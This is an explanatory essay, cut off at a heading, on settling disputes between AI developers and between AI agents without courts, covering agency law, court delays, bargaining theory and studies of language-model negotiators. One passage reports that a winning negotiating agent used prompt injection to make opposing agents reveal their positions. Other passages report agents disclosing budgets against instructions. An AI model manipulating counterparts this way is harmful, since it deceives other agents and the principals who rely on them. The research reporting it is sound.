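# Settling disputes between AI developers or AI agents without courts

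## What the disputes are about and what a settlement needs

AI developers, the companies that train AI models, have disputes with one another over contracts, copied models, access to each other's systems and promises about safety. A newer kind of dispute, over work, payment and shared resources, arises from the dealings of AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, sign or negotiate with little or no human review of each step. Parties can take either kind to court or settle it privately. Private methods range from negotiation to arbitration (a binding decision by private judges whom the parties agreed to in advance) to computer programs that hold the money and pay it out by fixed rules. Arbitration is centuries old, but many of the systems for agents date from 2025 or 2026 and have had little use.

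Two invented cases show the range of disputes. Osmund, a developer, pays its rival Larkfield $4 million for a year's access to Larkfield's model, under a contract that forbids Osmund to use the outputs "to train a competing model". Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is a cheap way to copy a rival's abilities. Five months in, Osmund releases a model whose mistakes look oddly like those of Larkfield's model, and Larkfield cuts off access. Osmund replies that its engineers used the outputs only to score and filter their own training data, and it wants back the $2.3 million it paid for the remaining seven months.

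In the other case, the purchasing agents for a biology lab and a map-maker jointly order 1,000 hours of processor time at $2 an hour, because the supplier gives a discount on large orders. The agents agree that the lab will get 600 hours for use "overnight" and the map-maker will get 400 for use by day. The supplier then delivers only 800 hours, and the map-maker's agent reports that the lab's jobs ran until eight in the morning and used 40 of the map-maker's hours. The dispute is worth $480 in total, and no employee of either company has read the agreement.

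### Whose dispute it is

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a language model plans a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. Nothing in that loop makes the agent a legal party. In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), a model statute for the states to adopt, treats an "electronic agent" as a tool whose actions bind its user, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. The version in force in Massachusetts, *Automated transactions; contracts* (Massachusetts Legislature), allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. So the lab and the map-maker have a contract, and each is a principal, the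 person or company that an agent acts for and that is legally bound by the result.

English law starts from a similar premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is an expert body that states how English law applies to new technology. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Taskforce published its final view on AI harms in July 2026, and that its reasoning begins with the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable. The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, concerns harms that nobody intended, so it supports the premise but does not help the map-maker work out what the lab owes under a bargain between two agents.

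Xu (2026) instead concludes in *The Agent Economy* that, because agents have no legal status and nobody can sue them, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out funds by fixed rules) has to act as judge and enforcer. That doesn't follow when someone can sue the agent's principal, as the map-maker can sue the lab. The argument does hold where nobody can find the principal, as when an agent trades under a cryptographic key with no name attached.

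Even a known principal may deny that it authorised the deal. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), which runs arbitrations, asks what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority. The Uniform Act's drafters left it to other law to decide whose act an electronic record is. They also foresaw that agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to adapt the Act's definition of an agent if that happened. Agents built on language models have arguably reached that point. For now, designers mostly follow the existing rule. Under *ADRP* (2026), a draft internet protocol for agent disputes, an agent may flag a problem but only its principal may file a claim.

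### Facts, meaning and interests

Some disputes are about facts, such as whether Osmund's engineers used Larkfield's outputs in training, or at what hour the lab's jobs stopped. Somebody with the right records could find the answer. A referee can recompute a contested piece of work. A specialist named in the contract can inspect the logs and give a binding answer to one technical question, a process lawyers call expert determination. A smart contract can check a cryptographic proof and pay. All of these methods fail when the records do not exist, or when one side holds all of them and nobody can tell whether it has altered them.

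The parties may agree on every fact and still disagree about what their agreement means. For example, they may dispute whether scoring training data is a way "to train a competing model", or whether "overnight" extends to eight in the morning. Recomputation can't settle such disputes, because somebody has to read the agreement and judge what it required. Arbitrators and expert panels do this. Language models that the parties have asked to rule and juries of people who hold a project's cryptocurrency token do it too, though these methods are more experimental. *ADRP* makes a similar distinction, with separate paths for cryptographic and "semantic" disputes.

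The remaining disputes are over interests, meaning who gets what. The two purchasing agents never agreed on who would bear a shortfall. A proportional split would give the lab 480 of the 800 hours and the map-maker 320, but the map-maker would prefer its full 400. The logs and the wording of the agreement don't determine the split. The parties can negotiate one, or hold an auction, which gives the hours to whoever will pay most. Coercion can also settle the dispute, in the sense that a threat leaves a party worse off if it refuses. An arbitrator can divide the hours if the parties grant that power, but is then writing a bargain for them rather than finding an existing answer. Larkfield and Osmund have the same problem once somebody has ruled on the past, because they still have to settle whether access resumes and on what terms.

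Escrow makes a decision easy to carry out because a third party or a program holds the money until a stated condition is met. A bond makes a false claim costly because a party puts up money in advance and loses it if its claim fails. Neither device answers any of these questions, so someone or something else must still decide who won.

The classification matters because a mechanism built for one kind of dispute tends to produce a wrong result, with no sign of error, when it is used for another. In Xu's example, one agent deposits payment for a computation, another submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract verifies the proof and releases the money. This settles the matter completely if a proof can establish that the computation is correct. For a translation or a market study, a proof can establish that the file arrived but not that the work is any good, so a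 contract that pays on arrival releases the money without checking quality.

### Without courts, and why

Here, "without courts" means that no court decides the merits (who is right and who owes what). A court may still enforce the result, such as by ordering the loser to pay an arbitral award. A lawsuit that the parties settle before judgment also counts. Above the Law's *The Trajectory Of Civil Cases In Federal Court* (2021) covers about five million American cases filed since 2000. Settlement was the most common outcome, at 31%, while jury and judge-only trials together made up about 1%. The data have coding problems, as the article notes, but trials are clearly rare.

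The usual complaint about courts is delay, but estimates of it vary. The law firm Goodwin, in *The Case for Keeping AI Disputes Out of Court* (2026), says the average federal civil case takes nearly three years. GenLayer, a company building a blockchain court for AI agents, claims 344 days in *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age*. Both companies have something to sell, and neither figure fits official statistics very well. According to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026), the median civil case in the year to June 2026 took 6.9 months from filing to disposition, while cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months from filing to trial.

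Goodwin's "nearly three years" is therefore about right for a case that goes to trial and far too long for an average one. Very few go that far. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* (2025) counts 1,462 cases that ended during trial in the year to September 2025, out of 355,243, or about one in 240. (The median for all cases in that year was 15.6 months, but this is a trap: a single district, Northern Florida, closed 148,428 cases with a median age of 47.7 months, which looks like one mass litigation winding up. Most other districts had medians below ten months.)

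GenLayer gives no source for the 344 days. The figure probably comes from the Above the Law article, which reports a mean of exactly 344 days. That mean covers every kind of federal civil case filed since 2000 and closed by 2021, including prisoners' petitions and student-loan recoveries. It excludes cases still open, so it is a little low. Contxto, a news site, later wrongly applied the same figure to "complex disputes" in its coverage of a platform for agent disputes. In the 2021 data, product-liability injury cases averaged 787 days, and cases decided by a judge at trial averaged 831.

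In one of the two invented cases, Larkfield might have sued in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. The median case there took 7.7 months overall and 36.9 months for the few that ended at trial. If the parties need a judge to hear the evidence on distillation, the case would probably take about three years, and both models will be obsolete by then. In the other case, the lab and the map-maker would find even seven months absurd for a dispute over $480.

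The courts may also be getting busier because of AI. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) cites research by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy in which suits by people without a lawyer rose to 16.8% of federal filings in fiscal 2025, from an earlier average of 11%. The official median case length shows no slowdown so far (it was 8.6 months in 2021), though a surge in suits that judges dismiss quickly would lower the median.

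For developers, secrecy is probably the better reason to stay out of court. A party to a lawsuit can demand the other side's training data, model designs and algorithms. Goodwin mentions a recent case in which a court ordered OpenAI to hand over a contested training dataset despite its objection that the data were competitively sensitive, though the court kept the material under seal. Larkfield would face such demands too, and to prove distillation it may also have to reveal how it detects distillation to the company that would most like to know. Private proceedings do not remove this difficulty, since an arbitrator also needs evidence, but they let the parties agree beforehand on who may see it and under what conditions.

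Disputes between agents are hard to settle because the claims are many and small. Federico Ast, who founded a service that uses token-holders as jurors, asked the UN's trade-law commission who would go to court, or to international arbitration, against an anonymous party over $500. Ast has a product to promote, but the arithmetic supports his point. An arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and needs twenty hours costs $10,000. Xu imagines agents paying a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model, in which case any human attention would cost more than the sum in dispute. Private systems already handle large volumes of small claims. Eidenmüller and colleagues repeat an estimate that eBay and PayPal deal with about 60 million disagreements a year, 90% of them by technology alone. GenLayer also claims that a court case costs at least $100,000. That is hard to reconcile with the share of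 people who now file without a lawyer, although a contested commercial case with lawyers on both sides could easily cost that much.

Finally, the parties may be in different countries. The map-maker must first work out which country's courts have authority over a deal that two programs made on a third company's server. If it wins but the lab's assets are in another country, it may have to ask a court there to recognise the judgment. Courts can enforce foreign judgments, so GenLayer goes too far in stating that they do not, but a second proceeding abroad makes sense only for large sums.

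### Four tasks and two measures

A court finds the facts, decides what follows from them, enforces the decision and corrects errors. People who settle a dispute without a court have to find someone else to do each of these jobs. Larkfield and Osmund could name an engineer to examine the training records and a panel of arbitrators to interpret the contract. They could put the disputed $2.3 million in escrow so that the winner doesn't have to collect it from the loser, and agree on a short period in which either side may challenge a mistake.

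Most mechanisms do only some of this. Negotiation produces a decision without establishing any facts, and two negotiators can reach a stable deal while each believes the other is lying. Recomputation only establishes a fact. Xu's smart contract checks, decides and pays in a single step, which makes it fast, but his example includes no way to get the money back if the code was wrong. Every chance to reopen a decision delays payment and gives the loser another way to stall, so designs meant to produce results in seconds usually have limited means of correcting mistakes.

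The two measures for comparing mechanisms are legitimacy and enforceability. An outcome is legitimate to the extent that the parties, and outsiders affected by it, have reasons to accept it: consent to the procedure, a neutral decider, a hearing for each side, and a stated explanation for the decision. For example, if Larkfield and Osmund were fighting over a broken safety pledge, a confidential deal might satisfy both companies but give the public no reason to accept it.

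Enforceability means that something makes the losing party comply, whether state force, assets that somebody already holds, the prospect of lost business, or fear of retaliation. Which of these is available depends largely on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents governed by a single organisation, agents from several organisations under an agreed set of rules, and agents on open networks with no central authority. Inside one company, a manager can overrule both agents. A marketplace with common rules can hold deposits and expel a member who will not pay. On an open network there may be nobody who can do either, so a winner who has not secured the money beforehand may never be paid.

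A process can meet one of the two measures and fail the other. When Larkfield switched off Osmund's access, the sanction took effect at once and needed no one's cooperation, but Larkfield had acted as both accuser and judge. A panel of respected engineers could hear both sides, publish careful reasons and order Larkfield to refund the $2.3 million. But if Larkfield had never agreed to be bound and no third party held the money, it could ignore the order and keep the money.

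## Negotiation and binding commitments

Two parties who distrust each other can still settle a dispute by negotiation, because a fight would cost them both. Suppose A and B contest a stake worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10, whether the fight is a lawsuit, a boycott or a war. On average, A would end up with 60 − 10 = 50 and B with 40 − 10 = 30. So A should refuse any split that gives it less than 50, and B should refuse any split that gives A more than 70. The splits that give A between 50 and 70 form the bargaining range, where both sides prefer a settlement to a fight.

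Fearon (1995) derived this result for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the stake, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 20 points. A range therefore exists whenever fighting costs anything, provided the parties can divide the stake and do not enjoy gambling.

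Many splits fall within the range, and in 1950 John Nash proposed a way to choose one. He wanted a rule that never chooses a split if both sides would prefer another, treats both sides the same when their positions are identical, does not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, and gives the same answer if an option it would not have chosen is removed. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here the product is (x − 50)(70 − x), where x is A's share, and it is largest at x = 60.

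That answer matches A's 60% chance of winning only because the two sides have equal costs. If fighting cost B 30, the range would run from 50 to 90 and Nash's solution would give A 70, even though A's case is no stronger. A negotiated settlement depends on each side's cost of fighting as well as the strength of its case, so either side can gain leverage by threatening to raise the other's costs.

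The same calculation applies to the developers' dispute, in which Osmund wants $2.3 million back from Larkfield. Suppose Osmund has a 60% chance of winning in court and each company would spend $400,000 on the case. On average, Osmund would net $980,000 and Larkfield would lose $1.78 million. Any refund between those figures is better for both than going to court, and the midpoint is $1.38 million. If Larkfield also wants to avoid explaining in court how it detects distillation, it should be willing to pay more.

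### Why rational parties still fight

If there is always a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, it is puzzling that anyone fights. Fearon thinks that most explanations of war miss this puzzle, because they explain why fighting might look attractive but not why the parties could not find a better deal. He accepts three explanations: a party has private information and a motive to misstate it, the parties cannot make binding promises, or the stake cannot be divided.

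Private information can leave no settlement that both sides would accept. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.65. A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 65 − 10 = 55, so a settlement would have to give them 105 in total when only 100 is available. In general, no deal exists when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than one plus the total cost of fighting, measured as a share of the amount in dispute. Here the estimates add up to 1.25 and the cost is 0.20.

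Fearon argues that the two sides often can't credibly share what they know. He borrows the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't. Osmund knows what is in its training records, but it would claim that the records clear it whether or not they do, so Larkfield learns little from the claim.

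Software could help with part of this by taking a secret limit from each side, announcing only whether the limits overlap, and settling at the midpoint if they do. If Osmund honestly reports a minimum of $980,000 and Larkfield honestly reports a maximum of $1.78 million, Osmund gets $1.38 million. But if Osmund claims a minimum of $1.4 million, it gets $1.59 million, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Larkfield has the same reason to understate its maximum. If Osmund reports $1.5 million and Larkfield reports $1.3 million, the program announces that no deal is possible, even though their true limits overlap.

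A better formula can't fully fix this. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's 1983 proof that when a buyer and a seller each have a private price limit, no procedure can always complete the worthwhile trades if it must also make honesty each side's best strategy, leave neither side worse off for taking part, and run without an outside subsidy. Software helps more with facts that somebody can check. For example, a tamper-proof log of Osmund's training runs would narrow the disagreement about who would win, though it wouldn't show how long Osmund is prepared to keep litigating.

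More information does not always bring peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) objects that models built on private information imply that a satisfied state would always rather concede than fight once it knows what its rival wants. But in 1939, as Britain's leaders became more confident about what Hitler wanted, they concluded that they would rather fight than grant it.

Powell puts more weight on the inability to make binding promises, especially when power is about to shift. Suppose A and B dispute an income of 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a fight takes all the income that remains. A fight still costs each side 10, once. A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.9 from the second year on. After the shift, A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 by fighting, so it would leave B at most 100 for the last nine years. Even if A gave B all of the first year's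 income, B would end up with at most 200. B can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 by fighting today. A would be willing to promise B 400 over the ten years, since that leaves A with 600 against the 590 it expects from fighting now. But B knows that A would gain by breaking the promise in the second year, so B fights today.

This problem is severe for AI developers because their relative strength can change with each new model. In Fearon's hardest cases, the thing being negotiated affects who is stronger later, as access to a rival's model does. If Larkfield restores Osmund's access in return for a promise, and Osmund uses it to catch up, Osmund will have less need to keep the promise.

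An ordinary contract solves much of this when a court can enforce it, and the parties can renegotiate as their positions shift, as Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2025. Without a court, a program can make a promise binding if it controls the thing promised. For example, it can release money on a schedule or cap the number of requests that Osmund may send to Larkfield's model. It cannot control what Osmund's engineers do with outputs stored on Osmund's own machines.

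Fearon himself finds indivisible stakes the least persuasive of the three. His example is the dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which helped to start the Franco-Prussian War. Parties can usually get round this problem by paying cash, linking the issue to another one, taking turns, or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because both sides prefer some arrangements to a fight even when the prize is indivisible, but nothing obliges them to keep to those arrangements. For instance, a lottery with the same odds as a war would avoid the war's destruction, but the loser could still start the war. A program can run a draw that neither side can rig, and can hand over the prize if it holds the prize. If the prize is an exclusive deal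 with a chip supplier, the outcome still depends on the loser accepting the result.

These obstacles explain why a fight is possible but don't predict when one will happen. Erik Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, a designer who removes one obstacle lowers the chance of a breakdown, but by an unknown amount.

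### Two ways to run the bargaining

A negotiation protocol sets who may say what, and when. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed the best-known one, alternating offers, in 1982. One party proposes a split. The other either accepts, which ends the bargaining, or refuses and makes its own proposal, and so on. Each refusal delays agreement, and the model represents the loss from delay with a discount factor. A party with a factor of 0.9 values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today.

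Suppose both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and are dividing the 20 points by which a deal beats a fight. Let x be the fraction that a proposer can secure. If B refuses A's offer, B becomes the proposer and can secure x in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now. A should offer B 0.9x and keep the rest, so x = 1 − 0.9x, and x is about 0.526. A takes 10.5 of the 20 points, for a total of 60.5, and B accepts at once. As the delay between rounds shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and A's total approaches Nash's 60.

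Unequal patience has a bigger effect. If A proposes first and has a discount factor of 0.9, while B's is 0.8, the general formula gives A (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 71%, of the gains. As Powell notes, the model has a unique equilibrium in which the parties agree without delay. The result holds only if each side knows how patient the other is, and, like Nash's solution, it does not show who deserves what.

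In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin proposed a monotonic concession protocol for software agents, in which both sides propose a split at the same time. If either proposal gives the other side at least as much as it asked for, they have a deal. Otherwise each side must repeat its proposal or concede something, and it may never take back a concession. If neither concedes, the negotiation fails and both sides get the conflict outcome.

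The protocol does not specify which agent should concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a rule from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, under which each agent calculates how much risk of conflict it can accept. It divides the gain it would lose by accepting the other side's proposal by the gain it would get from its own. An agent with little to lose from conflict has a high figure. The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough to make the other agent's figure the lower one. If the figures are equal, the agents can toss a coin.

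In the example with a range of 50 to 70, using whole points, A starts by asking for 68 and B by offering 56.

| Round | A asks for | B offers A | A's risk figure | B's risk figure | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 56 | 12/18 = 0.67 | 12/14 = 0.86 | A |
| 2 | 63 | 56 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 7/14 = 0.50 | B |
| 3 | 63 | 58 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 5/12 = 0.42 | A |
| 4 | 61 | 58 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 3/12 = 0.25 | B |
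| 5 | 61 | 60 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 1/10 = 0.10 | A |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | | | Deal |

They finish at Nash's split because Zeuthen's rule makes each concession raise the product of the two gains. The rule suits machines because it is short, always terminates, and gives a reason for every step. But each agent needs to know the other's limit to calculate the other's risk figure. If B can convince A that B's fallback is worth 40 instead of 30, the range shrinks to 50–60 and the same procedure settles at 55. The private-information problem therefore remains, because the result depends on what each agent believes about the other's limit.

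### Programs that bind themselves

When the parties are programs, each may be able to read the other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that this can make cooperation stable even if the parties meet only once. Suppose the lab and the map-maker share processor time again, and each can stay within its hours or overrun. Overrunning gains an agent $80 and costs the other $120. Each does better by overrunning whatever the other does, so both overrun and each loses $40.

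Each principal could instead submit a program that receives the other's source code as input. Suppose both submit the same program: "if the other program's text is identical to mine, stay within the hours; otherwise overrun". The texts match, so both stay within their hours. If the lab switched to a program that always overruns, the map-maker's program would find a different text and overrun too, and the lab would lose $40 instead of breaking even. Neither side gains by switching. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent.

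Matching text is a brittle test, since one extra space would break the deal. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) suggests a program that usually simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. With a small fixed probability, it instead cooperates without simulating anything, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. This works between programs written by different people in different styles.

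Both versions assume that each program can see the other's complete code and that the code shown is the code that will run. A smart contract meets both conditions, because its code is public and the network runs it, but it can control only assets on the blockchain. An agent built on a language model meets neither condition. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which the developer usually keeps secret, and on a prompt, which its principal has good reason to hide. Nobody can yet reliably predict an agent's choices by inspecting its weights. The other side could run a copy of the agent, but only if it were given the model. A principal can also show an honest program and run a different one, or overrule the program by hand after it cooperates. Special hardware can certify which code a machine loaded, which helps guard against substitution but does not make the code easier to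 understand.

Even with perfect transparency, the parties may clash. Tennenholtz's result allows both a 69 to 31 split and a 51 to 49 split, so A might submit a program that accepts only the first while B submits one that accepts only the second. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) looks for changes to the agents' instructions that leave each principal no worse off than under the original instructions, however the agents would have bargained. It doesn't try to choose the right split.

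Suppose each agent can insist or yield. If only A's agent insists, the split is 65 to 35; if only B's does, it is 55 to 45; if both yield, it is 60 to 40. If both insist, they fight and end up with 50 and 30. Before they know which of these will happen, the principals could agree to replace any fight with a lottery that keeps A's 60% chance of winning. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so each side does better by 10 than it would by fighting.

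But if the agents know that a clash now leads to a harmless lottery, they will both insist every time. A would then average 60 in cases where its agent would previously have got 65, so A might reject the change. The principals must therefore instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if a clash still meant a damaging fight. The agents then insist and yield as often as before, no outcome gets worse, and clashes do less damage. In the paper's example, two sides contest a territory without bringing their armies, and their representatives bargain as they would have with armies behind them.

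This spares the principals from having to predict the bargaining, but each must be able to confirm that the other's agent has the instruction and will follow it. An agent that secretly treated the lottery as harmless would insist more often and win more. For a language model, this confirmation is at least as hard as confirming the source code, because the instruction may be in the prompt while the behaviour depends on the training.

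Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied contracts between learning agents in *Get It in Writing* (2022), an early work on the subject that did not use code-reading. Before a game began, one agent could propose a contract that moved reward between the players depending on what they did, such as a payment from anyone who overused a shared resource. If the others accepted, the environment enforced the transfers automatically. The researchers proved that with full observation and a rich enough set of contracts, the equilibria of the game with contracts maximise the total reward. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and found that contracts helped in the prisoner's dilemma and in simulated worlds with shared resources.

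This is the most practical of the three ideas for the lab and the map-maker. It requires a meter that records who used which hours and someone who can transfer the money, for instance from escrow, but no one has to see inside an agent. With a charge of $120 for each overrun, the lab would lose $40 by taking hours worth $80, so it would stop taking them.

### What happens when language models bargain

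Most of the agents that companies now deploy negotiate in ordinary language rather than by Zeuthen's rule or a published program. Researchers have begun to measure how well these agents do, but nearly all the experiments concern sales rather than disputes. In a sale, the parties usually lose little by walking away and neither accuses the other of a breach, so the results apply only partly to an argument about unpaid refunds. They are most informative about how the parties divide a bargaining range, because a range has the same structure in both settings.

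In the largest early experiment, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators that all ran on the same model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini. Every agent faced every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. A second model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals more often, and they earned more overall when trading one issue against another could benefit both sides. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got a smaller share of the value and dominant agents got a larger one.

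The agent that ranked highest across the competition's main measures was both polite and well prepared. Following its instructions, it analysed its role, priorities, price limits and counterpart before speaking, and kept the analysis hidden. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and placed in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how its counterparts rated the experience.

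Bergemann and colleagues had five frontier models play buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations, with private limits and with formal offers kept separate from chat. The best performer opened with an extreme price, conceded gradually, and got both the largest share and the highest rate of deals. Cautious buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share and the fewest deals. These findings are compatible with the result on warmth if warmth is mostly a matter of tone, because an agent can be friendly and still refuse to move on price.

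So far this resembles advice for human negotiators. It is harder to say whether a principal can get a larger share by paying for a stronger model.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that a stronger model can get a better price when it negotiates with a weaker one. They had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices and estimated wholesale costs. Negotiations ran for up to 30 rounds, with five different buyer budgets. When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bought from a copy of itself, it got an average discount of 6.1%. When it bought from GPT-3.5, the discount was 17.4%. Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers did, paying between 1% and 2% more than a strong buyer would have.

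Zhu and colleagues also report that the weakest seller "earns 14.13% less". This figure compares average payments, so it measures revenue, and the percentage loss of profit would be larger. The average payment was about $1.4 million across 39 products that also included electronics and cars, so a few expensive properties must account for most of it. The discounts make the direction of the effect clear enough, but the exact percentage is a poor guide to what would happen to someone selling a laptop.

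Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. In December 2025 the company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in four parallel markets without human intervention. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. People carried out the trades from only one market, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

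For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, both sizeable amounts given the average price of $20.05. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that its estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on price, which is somewhat at odds with the competition, where only the instructions varied. However, the competitors refined their prompts to win prizes, while Anthropic's employees made passing remarks in an interview of under ten minutes.

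### Whether the stronger model always wins

In the newest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller over a quantity and a total payment. The setting has a known equilibrium, so Liang and Xu could compare the models' behavior with that of perfectly rational players.

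Stronger models achieved more of the possible joint gains, 98.9% for the top tier and 91.0% for the bottom tier. The models needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for rational players. With the experiment's discounting, this delay would destroy between 21% and 34% of the gains. Liang and Xu rightly treat that discounting as a stress test, because a few extra rounds between two programs may take only seconds.

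How the models divided the gains depended more on which company had made them than on how strong they were. When models from the same company faced each other, buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Strength helped within one company, where replacing GPT-5.2 as buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But it often didn't help against other companies' models, and Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to its rivals' strongest models. *Project Deal* compared two models from one company, so it probably overstates how generally a buyer can expect a stronger model to get more.

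The patience level in each agent's prompt had the largest effect, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. Rubinstein's model would suggest this, but it treats patience as a fact about the party. A principal in a hurry can instruct its AI agent to act patiently. Both agents in the experiment knew each other's patience for certain. In an open market, any agent could claim to be patient, and a sensible counterpart would presumably discount the claim.

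A buyer's bargaining strength comes largely from its alternatives, because the best of them sets the worst deal it should accept, but agents can be poor at using the alternatives they have. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when given the three best matches for each request. When the search returned 100 results instead, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on offer, and all of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received. This gave fast responses an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as that of quality, so a seller facing such a buyer would do better to answer first than to bargain well.

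Some agents also make deals outside the bargaining range. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.5%. Buyer agents often revealed their budgets despite instructions not to, and sellers then raised their demands to match, sometimes above the retail price. Other buyer agents kept haggling until the round limit after the seller had named its final price. Liang and Xu found that models in their bottom tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

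The best models have therefore mostly stopped making this mistake, at least in a simple experiment that gives them all the formulas. Cheap models still make it, and a principal with thousands of disputes worth a few dollars each will want a cheap model. A few lines of ordinary code outside the model can reject any deal beyond the principal's limit, and Liang and Xu recommend such automated checks for weaker models. The check would still let through a bad deal within the limit.

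### Consent to a deal nobody noticed losing

A negotiated settlement is usually legitimate because the parties consented to it. But when agents negotiate, the principal has agreed only to use an agent and typically hasn't seen the terms before they become binding. Consent then depends on whether the principal can judge afterwards how well the agent did.

*Project Deal* suggests that principals can't. Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which is compatible with chance. The people whom Haiku represented had worse prices and did not notice. (They were colleagues trading ping-pong balls with gift money, so they may not have been looking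 very hard.)

Rich parties have always hired better lawyers, but a client can usually see that the other side has a more expensive lawyer, and may hire another or refuse to bargain. Someone whose agent loses two dollars on every trade has no such warning. A deal inside the bargaining range still leaves even the losing side better off than no deal. But the problem is worse in a dispute than in a sale, because a party with a valid claim expects the settlement to bear some relation to the claim. If the map-maker recovers 10 of its 40 lost hours because the lab paid for a better model, the map-maker has settled its claim without anyone considering whether the lab broke the agreement.

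Principals can reduce the problem by having both sides use the same model, although Liang and Xu's results show that a model may still favour buyers or sellers. They could also settle the division themselves by agreeing on a rule in advance. If the lab and the map-maker had agreed in writing that any shortfall would reduce both allocations in proportion, there would have been no private limits to lie about and no advantage from a better negotiator.

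Trickery is a more serious threat to consent than a difference in skill. The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the model receiving it obeys them. Its messages made opposing agents disclose their bargaining positions, and it then pressed for the best price they had revealed. Its counterparts rated it in the bottom 4% of all agents. Those counterparts were models, though, and a human principal might see only a signed deal at a poor price. If the principal finds the injected command in the transcript, they will want to cancel the deal, but the side that profited has no reason to agree. More negotiation is unlikely to help, so the principals need someone else to decide whether the deal stands.

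## Arbitration and expert panels between AI companies

Companies that want someone else to decide a dispute usually choose an arbitrator. Arbitration gets more help from the state than any other private method, because courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's decision, called an award, without reviewing whether it was correct. In return, the loser can almost never appeal. The dispute between Osmund and Larkfield illustrates the steps, if we assume that their access contract contains an arbitration clause.

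### From the clause to the award

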